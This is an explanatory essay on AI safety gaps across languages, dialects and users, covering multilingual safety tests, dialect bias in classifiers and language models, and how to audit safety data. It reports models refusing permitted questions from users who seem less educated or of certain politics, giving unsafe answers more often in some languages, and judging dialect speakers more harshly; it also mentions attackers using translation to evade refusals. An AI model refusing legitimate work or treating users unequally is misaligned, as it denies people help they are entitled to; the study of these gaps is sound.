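Each prompt pairs a short question with a picture, and neither is alarming alone. A user might ask about packing the object shown, an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in many countries but illegal in Singapore. The researchers separate danger from offence. Giving someone a clock is physically harmless, but the Chinese phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral, so a model's recommendation to give one would be safe but culturally inappropriate.

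The table shows how often three unnamed open-weight models gave unsafe answers. Model A is the largest and C the smallest. Each row compares English with a local language on requests from the same place.

| Place and local language | A, English | A, local | B, English | B, local | C, English | C, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 5% | 18% | 5% | 5% | 18% | 62% |
| India, Hindi | 16% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 17% | 46% |
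| India, Tamil | 16% | 17% | 3% | 13% | 17% | 55% |
| South Korea, Korean | 10% | 13% | 20% | 24% | 57% | 46% |
| Pakistan, Urdu | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Singapore, Malay | 20% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Singapore, Tamil | 20% | 14% | 3% | 19% | 24% | 64% |
| Taiwan, Traditional Chinese | 17% | 0% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Only model C does clearly worse outside English. Its simple average is 20 percent over the six English tests and 39 percent over the eight local-language tests. The same averages are 11 and 9 percent for model A, and 7 and 9 percent for model B. Comparing places would be unfair because each team wrote its own requests.

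Most of the individual differences are too uncertain to interpret. The published fractions are consistent with groups of only about 15 to 75 prompts, so one answer can change a rate for Pakistan by 6 points. Model C's 40-point gap between English and Tamil in Singapore is better supported. The gap is about three times its standard error if the rates come from 29 English and 22 Tamil prompts, and about 2.4 times if there were only 11 Tamil prompts. The published fractions fit either case. The Indian requests gave a similar gap for Tamil.

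A group of language models judged the answers. When the tested model had few violations, the judges missed 61 to 68 percent of the violations that people had found. The true violation rates for A and B are therefore probably higher. If the judges also miss more violations in some languages than in others, even the direction of a small gap between languages could be wrong.

### Ability, translation and scoring

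None of these language tests shows that safety data caused a gap. The researchers compared finished models without changing the data, and at least three other causes could produce the same results.

The most obvious reason a model may be less safe in some languages is that it is worse at them. Parrish and colleagues also checked the grammar of the answers. In English, at most 1.7 percent were badly ungrammatical, often to the point of gibberish. In the local languages, the figure was 18 to 29 percent everywhere except Taiwan, where it was 0.6 percent. Factual mistakes, including misidentified pictures, were also more common in every local language except Traditional Chinese. A model that mistakes a poisonous seed for a snack will give dangerous advice however good its safety training is. Models are usually weak in a language because they saw too little text in it during the first stage of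 training, long before anyone collects safety data.

Some failures may come from missing context instead. When the Pluralis researchers told models the location or the hazard, the answers changed. A model may be able to state Singapore's law on e-cigarettes but fail to apply it because it hasn't been told that the user is in Singapore.

Translation can also distort a test. To separate this from other causes, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model borrowed from exam scoring, which treats each language model as a pupil and each request as a question:

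$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The parameter $\theta_j$ is model $j$'s general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much that safety changes in language $L$. The parameter $\beta_i$ is how hard request $i$ is to handle safely in English. Language $L$ adds difficulty $\gamma_L$ to every request and a further $\tau_{iL}$ to request $i$ in particular. The parameter $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply request $i$ separates safer models from less safe ones.

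Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 1 and all the terms except $\tau_{iL}$ add up to 1.5. The chance of a safe answer is then 82 percent if $\tau_{iL}$ is 0 and 62 percent if it is 1. A large $\tau_{iL}$ suggests something unusual about one request in one language, such as a bad translation.

Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, but poor translation did produce some extreme values. For example, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with extreme values and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also cites evidence that some harms change meaning in translation and that safety systems then miss them.

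The third possible cause is the scorer. Vij and colleagues found that their automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Those figures are as large as the gaps between English and other languages. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

The judge that Zhang and colleagues used was more reliable, matching two human evaluators on 93.2 and 96.6 percent of a sample of answers. But most GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations had harmful-answer rates of only 2 to 7 percent, about the same size as the judge's error, so small language gaps for those models may not be real. Grok's gap of almost 10 points between English and Bengali is harder to explain by judge error.

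### Whether safety training carries over between languages

If safety training in English also protects people who write in Bengali, Bengali's small share of the safety data matters less. Similarly, extra recordings of Munster speech improved recognition of Connacht speakers in the Irish speech experiments.

There is reason to expect some safety training to carry over from one language to another. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse other kinds too, and they cite research that traces refusal to a single direction in a model's internal numbers. If a model uses the same mechanism in every language, safety examples in one language should help in the others. The small gaps for Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese are consistent with this, but they could also be explained by a developer collecting safety data in all three languages without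 disclosing it.

Safety training probably carries over only partly from one language to another. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that training on examples and human preferences often improved behaviour more in languages with plenty of text than in those with little. Safety training may have little effect in a language the model doesn't understand well. If so, adding safety examples in Javanese might help less than adding ordinary Javanese text.

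An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on the same number of safety examples, each copy in a different language, and then testing every copy in every language. The tests would need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a copy that refused more requests of both kinds in Javanese would look like a success.

### Classifiers that flag African American English

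The clearest evidence that labelled data can hurt one group comes from classifiers that flag offensive posts. These classifiers both flag harmless posts and let harmful ones through.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. Crowd workers had labelled each tweet as ordinary or as some kind of abuse, and a program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets in African American English were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

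The team then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors by dialect.

| Training data | Dialect of the tweet | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | African American English | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| First collection | White-aligned English | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Second collection | African American English | 26.0% | 4.2% |
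| Second collection | White-aligned English | 4.5% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers flagged far too many tweets in African American English and let through more of the bad tweets in white-aligned English. The figures measure both errors only approximately, because some of the tweets wrongly classified as "offensive" were labeled "hate speech", and the second collection counts spam among the bad tweets.

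Accuracy alone would have hidden the first classifier's tendency to flag tweets in African American English too often. The classifier matched the raters' labels on 94.3 percent of those tweets and on 87.5 percent of tweets in white-aligned English. The raters had labeled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the labels.

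The pattern also appeared in new tweets by people who had reported their own race. The first classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to call a Black author's tweet offensive as a white author's. Sap and colleagues assumed, but couldn't check, that neither group's tweets were more offensive on average.

An experiment with new crowd workers tested whether the labels themselves were at fault. One group saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The workers then said whether each tweet could offend anyone.

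| What the workers saw | "Yes" for tweets in African American English |
|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% |

The drop shows that the labels depended partly on how much the workers knew about the dialect. Of the workers, 75 percent were white, and some may also have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

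This evidence comes closer than the language tests to showing that the data caused the errors, because the team knew exactly what each classifier was trained on. But they didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see whether wrongful flags became rarer. The choice of tweets may also have contributed to the errors. The first collection started from a list of 1,000 terms associated with hate speech, and such a list can include words that are harmless among the people who use them.

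Unlike TIMIT, these collections contained plenty of African American English. Many of its speakers would dispute the labels on those tweets, however, and counting tweets by dialect would not have revealed that problem.

### The same meaning in two dialects

Chatbots may also react to dialect. Sociolinguists have long studied such reactions in people with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique for language models, using 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real", from a tweet about bad dreams, is translated as "they feel too real".

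The team put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the next word:

$$p(x \mid v(t_a)) \quad \text{and} \quad p(x \mid v(t_s))$$

$t_a$ and $t_s$ are the two versions of the tweet, $v$ is the sentence around them, and $x$ is a word such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mention race and both versions of the tweet mean the same thing, so a consistent difference must come from the dialect. Since people who speak differently may also write about different things, the team also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and found similar results.

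One study tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 favoured words such as "passionate" and "intelligent" when asked directly about African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when given only text in African American English. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

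These harmful judgements about a person differ somewhat from answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. They matter to users because a chatbot reads everything its users write, and they would matter more if an employer used a model to sort job applications.

Poor understanding of the dialect doesn't explain the results. Larger models predicted African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. The habitual "be", which speech recognisers often get wrong, triggered the stereotypes by itself.

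Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining text, which includes web pages that mock Black speech. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was further trained on human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the model associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named explicitly. When only the dialect was present, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

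Developers have filtered and trained against open racism, but Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers had no equivalent measure for dialect. If so, the gap in the safety data was in the choice of examples, and not necessarily in who wrote or rated them. A rater from any background who saw only questions that mention race could do little about how a model responds to dialect phrases such as "they be". The newest model in the study is GPT-4, so the exact figures are out of date.

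In a voice assistant, the recogniser might mistranscribe a request because of the speaker's dialect, and the language model might then react to any dialect features that remain in the transcript. If someone asks which two medicines they should not take together and the recogniser drops the "not", the reply could be dangerous even if the language model's safety data was fine. An error could also turn a harmless request into one that the model refuses. Word error rates don't measure how often either happens. Hofmann and colleagues note that their method would also work on models that take speech directly as input, where pronunciation could be a further cue.

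### Users who describe themselves

Other researchers have tested whether a model's answers change when they tell it about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, fluency in English and country. The questions covered science and common misconceptions, so nearly any refusal was a mistake.

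All three models tested (GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3) were less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the user seemed less educated or less fluent. The drop was largest for users who seemed both. On the science questions, GPT-4's small drop for less educated users could have been due to chance.

Refusals told a different story for each model.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
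|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused these users more often than users it had no information about, at about three times the rate. In one refusal, it wrote that the subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and women's health, but answered the same questions for others.

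Country alone had less effect. For highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences, but Claude did worse for the Iranian users.

The researchers suggest two causes but tested neither. Human raters may have rewarded models for withholding answers that might mislead someone who couldn't check them, or the original training text may link poor English with low intelligence. Many of the biographies were machine-written caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question. The set-up is less artificial now that some chatbots remember details from earlier conversations.

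Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, looked specifically at refusals. They gave GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each after an introduction from an invented user. Some requests were for political arguments and others for information that OpenAI's rules restricted. Stated politics had a large effect:

| Request | Refusals for conservative users | Refusals for liberal users |
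|---|---|---|
| A conservative argument | 44% | 76% |
| A liberal argument | 68% | 40% |

The refusal rates look high because the team kept only requests that the model refused for some, but not all, of the invented users. Differences between users would be much smaller for ordinary requests.

When users asked for restricted information, the model refused women more often than men, younger users more often than older ones, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. The difference by sex could have hurt either women or men, because women got more wrongful refusals if the requests were harmless, and men got more harmful answers if the requests were harmful.

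These differences are also less certain than they look because each group consisted of only five invented people. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of five people of the same race, refusals of restricted information still differed significantly between the sets. The gap between men and women could therefore come partly from the particular biographies. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers also got 5 to 10 points more refusals than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, and a shortage of Chargers fans among the raters probably did not cause that difference.

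OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it built the system that produced these refusals, so the study can't trace them to safety data. One plausible explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, which would teach a model to refuse to make arguments the user seems likely to dislike.

### Users' names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested how ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name, which reveals much less than a biography. The OpenAI researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers under different user names. A language model then compared the answers given to, for example, Melissa and Anthony. The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of conversations.

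One user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women tended to get education projects and men engineering projects, that would count as a harmful stereotype. Because a model's answers vary at random, the researchers subtracted cases where men got education projects and women got engineering ones. The wording of a request could matter more than the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some" in this request, the difference between the answers given to women and men disappeared.

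On average, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of answer pairs, and answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The main exception was story writing, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a stereotype rate above 2 percent. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally even rarer, but the automated judge's ratings of them matched human ratings less closely.

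Even a rate of 0.1 percent can affect many people when hundreds of millions use a product. But it is far smaller than the effects of the invented biographies, probably because a name is a weaker cue and because the requests came from real use instead of a list of requests chosen to be borderline.

Eloundou and colleagues also tested models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score highly. Across four models and several tasks, the final versions were roughly 3 to 12 times less biased. This is better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison of different products, and it runs against a simple version of the argument from speech recognition. Training on preferences reduced the differences between users, whatever the make-up of the group that supplied those preferences, though the comparison can't show whether a more varied group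 would have reduced them further.

The result doesn't conflict with the findings on dialect. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing the name on a message leaves out differences in how people write and what they ask about. A model could treat Melissa and Anthony alike when both write in standard English and still react badly when either writes "they be".

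## How to check safety data against a user population

The argument from speech ends with advice: developers should compare their safety data with the people who use their models. A list of raters can reveal that hardly any of them speak Swahili, but not whether the model treats Swahili speakers worse. A test of the model can reveal worse treatment, but not whether the choice of raters caused it. An audit therefore has to examine both the data and the model, which takes seven steps:

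1. Define the population the model serves.
2. Choose the traits to examine, such as language, age or sex.
3. Document what the data contain and who wrote, judged and attacked.
4. Compute each group's representation ratio.
5. Measure harmful answers and wrongful refusals for each group.
6. Look for the cause of any gap.
7. Fix it, then test every group again.

### The population and the traits

Defining the user population requires figures on who uses the model. A developer's own records cover only people who already use the product. Markl and McNulty cite a Google recogniser trained on what its makers called representative voice searches. People without a smartphone make few voice searches, and in 2021 about 15 percent of Americans had no smartphone, with wide differences by age and class.

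Suppose speakers of a dialect make up 10 percent of a country but only 4 percent of a voice assistant's users, because the assistant often mishears them. If they supply 4 percent of the recordings, their representation ratio is 1 relative to current users and 0.4 relative to the country. Both ratios are worth reporting.

Commercial priorities can also narrow the definition. Markl and McNulty retell an exchange at Apple in 2015, when a researcher working on Siri asked why the company was adding Singaporean English but not African American English. The supervisor replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market".

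The choice of traits to check matters just as much. HireVue, whose software ranks job applicants from recorded interviews, passed an independent audit that found its training data balanced by race, gender, region and job title. But Markl and McNulty point out that nobody had studied bias by accent among native and non-native speakers. The audit also found that applicants from minority backgrounds more often gave very short answers, which could put them at a disadvantage even with balanced training data.

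An auditor can't examine every combination of traits, because five languages, two sexes, three age bands and three levels of education already make 90 groups. Auditors can reasonably use earlier research to choose which traits to check. For language models, that research suggests language, dialect and apparent education.

### What to count as coverage

Safety data can cover a group through the prompts, the people who write them or the people who judge the answers. In an invented example, 5 percent of a chatbot's users write in Swahili.

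| What the developer counts | Swahili share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Swahili | 5% | 1.0 |
| Prompts that Swahili speakers wrote themselves | 1% | 0.2 |
| Raters who speak Swahili | 2% | 0.4 |
| Ratings those raters gave | 0.5% | 0.1 |

A developer could truthfully publish the first row and claim full coverage, even though most of the Swahili prompts are translations, which can miss local harms, and Swahili speakers gave few of the ratings. Auditors also need to count the prompts by subject, since a dataset can have many Swahili prompts but none about the medicines or laws that Swahili speakers ask about.

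Attackers need separate treatment because they may not resemble the average user. Someone trying to make a nerve agent may be one user in a million, and a chemist will test the model's defences against that person better than a panel matched to the census. Attackers can also use a translator to make harmful requests in languages they don't speak, so if a model refuses less reliably in Javanese, the weakness also endangers people outside Javanese-speaking communities.

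The people an AI system harms may not be its users. From 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It describes such images as abuse of women in particular. If most users of an image generator were men, a panel of raters matched to those users would include few of the people most at risk. The right comparison for this harm is with everyone the images could depict.

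### Documenting the data

Most of these counts are possible only if the developer recorded who did the work. Researchers have proposed several templates for such records. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposes one modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, labelling, suitable uses and maintenance. Their answers should list any subpopulations the dataset identifies, such as age groups, and the share of the data each makes up.

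Bender and Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, are designed for language data. They describe the language variety and the reasons for choosing the texts. They also give the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the people who produced the words and, separately, of the people who labelled them. This separation suits safety data well. In the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied, many of the people tweeting used African American English, and the problem was in the labels.

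*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) extends the datasheet to recorded speech, partly to help developers find suitable data on underrepresented groups. The researchers acknowledge that they can't control how people use the form and that it can only start a discussion about ethics. They also note that synthetic speech could enlarge datasets in languages with few recordings but raises doubts about diversity and authenticity.

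Synthetic safety data cause a similar problem, because a prompt written by a language model has no human author whose age or dialect can be recorded. The developer can still record which model wrote the prompt, who wrote the instructions and who checked the result. A bigger obstacle is that developers don't have to publish any of this, and recent system cards contain little of it.

### Representative or balanced data

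With good records, calculating a representation ratio takes one division, but deciding what the ratio should be is harder. Markl and McNulty argue that data should be balanced across groups, because a system trained on data that merely match a skewed population will still make more errors for small groups.

Balanced training data is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't guarantee equal results across groups. Training on equal hours of speech from each Irish dialect did not produce equal error rates, and a developer with a fixed budget can add examples from one group only by collecting fewer from another. Equal results are a better target, even if they require unequal amounts of data.

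Deciding how many raters to recruit from each group is partly a political choice. Equal numbers from every group would protect minorities from being outvoted, but would also give a group with 1 percent of the users as much influence as one with 60 percent. Keeping each group's ratings separate at least postpones the choice of how much weight each group gets and makes that choice visible.

The case for balance is much stronger for test data, because the developer can calculate the average error rate across users by weighting each group's rate by its share of the population. Suppose one group makes up 95 percent of users and has an error rate of 2 percent, while the other has a rate of 4 percent. A balanced test gives a simple average of 3 percent, and weighting corrects this to 2.1 percent. A proportional test would also give 2.1 percent, but the balanced test measures the small group properly.

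### How many prompts each group needs

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2 percent of one group's harmful requests and 4 percent of another's. The number of test prompts needed from each group to detect that difference is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Testing at the 5 percent level sets $z_{\alpha/2}$ at 1.96, and means accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the groups don't differ. Asking for 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the real difference, sets $z_{\beta}$ at 0.84. The result is

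$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0196 + 0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

A test of 10,000 prompts sampled in proportion to users would include only 500 from a group that makes up 5 percent of users. Comparing two groups of that size would have only about a 46 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the 500 prompts with the other 9,500 would raise the chance to between 60 and 80 percent, depending on the statistical test, because 9,500 prompts give a very precise error rate. But that comparison treats everyone else as one group. TIMIT's test set also had very small groups, including only three women from North Midland.

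Distinguishing an error rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent takes about 3,800 prompts per group, compared with 1,140 for rates of 2 and 4 percent. Measuring wrongful refusals requires a separate set of harmless prompts, so an audit of ten groups would take 22,800 prompts to detect a difference between 2 and 4 percent in both kinds of error. Ten groups make 45 possible pairs, and about two of those would show a false difference by chance at the 5 percent level. Correcting for this raises the requirement from 1,140 to about 2,400 prompts per group for each kind of error.

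The prompts must also be independent, and 20 prompts from one writer will tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per writer and $\rho$ is the correlation between prompts from the same writer. With 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The developer would then need about 3,300 prompts from 165 people in each group. Running the same prompt ten times doesn't produce ten independent results either.

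Matched prompts can reduce the sample size needed. If a developer writes each request in two dialects, and every request that fails in the better-served dialect also fails in the other, about 390 pairs are enough to distinguish a 2 percent failure rate from a 4 percent one. But matched prompts can't show differences in what the two groups ask about.

Patel and colleagues warn that a single measure of bias across many groups can mislead when the groups differ in size. Small groups are a problem even when they are all the same size, because their measured error rates can differ by chance. If ten groups each had 100 prompts and a true error rate of 3 percent, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 5 percentage points. With 1,140 prompts each, the difference would be about 1.5 points.

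### Gender Shades

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to balance sex and skin colour better than existing test sets did.

Microsoft's program had an overall error rate of 6.3 percent, but the rate was 20.8 percent for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people would have shown only part of this gap. Markl and McNulty cite the study that produced these figures as a successful example of examining two traits together.

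Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions, and added two more companies.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved greatly, while two companies that weren't in that audit had error rates similar to those the first three started with. This suggests that publishing results by group puts pressure on companies to act, but it doesn't prove it, because the companies weren't chosen at random and some could have tuned their programs to the published photographs. Unlike safety auditors, Buolamwini and Gebru could compare each guess with a fixed label. The gaps they found were so wide that about 270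 photographs of darker-skinned women were enough to show them.

### Tracing and fixing a gap

If a gap is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can start ruling out other causes. Testing the model on harmless factual questions shows whether it is weak in a group's language generally. Native speakers can check the translations, and people can rescore some answers from every group in case the automated judge is less reliable for some groups.

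If the gap remains, the developer can run the same test on the version of the model from before safety training. If the gap was already there, it did not start with the safety data, though better safety data might still close it. The strongest test is to retrain the model with more data from the affected group, and to do this several times because results vary between training runs. Outsiders can rarely run either test because they lack the earlier version of the model and the data.

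A fix needs the same scrutiny as the original model. Patel and colleagues tried to make a Dutch recogniser more robust by adding faster and slower copies of its training speech. These are the word error rates on read speech:

| Speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Native children | 41.6% | 35.1% |
| Native teenagers | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Non-native teenagers | 52.2% | 52.8% |
| Non-native adults | 57.2% | 58.5% |
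| Older adults | 27.7% | 26.7% |
| Average | 40.0% | 38.6% |

The average improved, but the two groups that already had the most errors did slightly worse. Similarly, when the team trained Whisper further on ordinary adult Dutch, its error rate fell from 34.1 to 28.2 percent for older adults but rose from 53.8 to 57.7 percent for non-native teenagers.

A safety fix could fail in the same way, or it could replace one kind of error with another by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The retest should cover every group and both kinds of error. It should also use new prompts, because a model can learn to handle the prompts that exposed the gap without improving on similar ones. Patel and colleagues also recommend asking users about their experiences, since no formula can measure how much a gap matters to the people affected.

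### Official guidance in the United States and Europe

NIST published its voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024 for organisations that build or use generative AI. It recommends measuring performance across demographic groups and subgroups, and notes that red teams with diverse demographics and expertise can help find flaws in the different settings where people use a system. It sets no ratios or sample sizes. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader risk framework that the profile supplements.

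The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on representative data cover only systems classed as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *Article 10* currently requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Developers must consider whom the system will be used on and where. Recruitment software would therefore have to suit the applicants, even though they don't operate it. Developers must also look for harmful biases and gaps in the data. The article doesn't define "sufficiently", so a developer could presumably defend either proportional or balanced data.

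These requirements do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. An ordinary chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so most safety training will still fall outside Article 10 after those dates.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate obligations that began in August 2025. The European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI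 signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The code's transparency chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones. Its documentation form, which the European Commission published with the code, has spaces for the data's geography and language, how people labelled the data, and any methods for dealing with bias. The recommended length for the answer on bias is 200 words. Providers give these answers to regulators on request and need not publish them. The form has no specific entry for the raters' languages, ages or countries.

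The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter lists surveys and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups, as one optional way to gather information about risks. It suggests that evaluators have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' relevant work. It doesn't mention their demographic backgrounds.

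Expert testers make sense for the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. The chapter also lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk, and its glossary includes adequate sample sizes, statistical power and agreement between raters as signs of a sound test. But a company could probably follow the whole code without finding out whether its model is less safe in Swahili.

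### Privacy, missing data, cost and crude categories

Auditing safety data by ethnicity, religion or health requires sensitive personal data, which EU law restricts. This became easier on 27 July 2026, when the new Article 4a took effect. The article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets developers of any AI model use such data to find and correct certain harmful biases, but doesn't oblige them to. They must show that the work is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" limit.

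Two of the other conditions could hamper an audit. Developers must not share the sensitive data with other parties, which makes independent checks harder. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so a later retest may need new volunteers. Sex, age and native language are not in the specially protected categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. Small pools of raters also create a privacy problem. If a red team has only one Hispanic member, publishing its results by ethnicity would reveal that person's answers.

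Many developers don't know their users' traits. Markl and McNulty doubt that technology companies could document or reliably infer the accent, age, gender and race of the people whose recordings they hold. Voluntary questions provide only some of this information. Most contributors to the English part of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated recordings, gave no information about their accent, and only 15 percent identified themselves as female.

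A developer can audit its data without profiling every user. It can estimate the population from surveys and pay a separate panel of volunteers to describe themselves and supply test material. Facebook used such a panel to collect the 846 hours of speech in its Casual Conversations dataset. Patel and colleagues report that one recogniser's error rate was 2.4 percent on clean audiobooks and 34.3 percent across the 12 groups in that dataset.

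The labour required is a fair objection to auditing many small groups. If a person spent one minute on each of the 22,800 answers in the ten-group example, scoring would take 380 hours, or 1,140 hours with three raters per answer. *STAR* spent 1,622 hours on labelling, so this is within reach of a research team, let alone a large company. Auditing all 90 combinations of traits would take nine times as long. Automated judges need less human labour, but people would have to check them separately in each language.

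Markl and McNulty think the deeper problem is that companies have little reason to spend money on communities they don't see as valuable markets. They suggest treating speech data as public infrastructure and point to Iceland and Estonia, whose governments have overseen the creation of open speech and language resources. Governments could fund safety tests in the same way, and some already fund tests in several languages.

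The last objection is that the categories are too crude. TIMIT grouped speakers by where they grew up, regardless of how they sounded. Common Voice has separate labels for Scottish English and the English of England, but only one for the United States and none for African American English. A group's average can also hide wide variation, as it did for Black speakers, whose error rates differed widely between Princeville and Rochester.

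An auditor can reduce the problem by measuring the relevant trait directly, for example by counting dialect features instead of relying on ethnicity. Patel and colleagues also describe a study that grouped speakers by how similar their voices were, without demographic labels. Safety auditors could similarly group the prompts on which a model fails and then ask who tends to write that way. They would still need some labels to find out whether the failures mainly affect particular groups, such as older people or recent immigrants.
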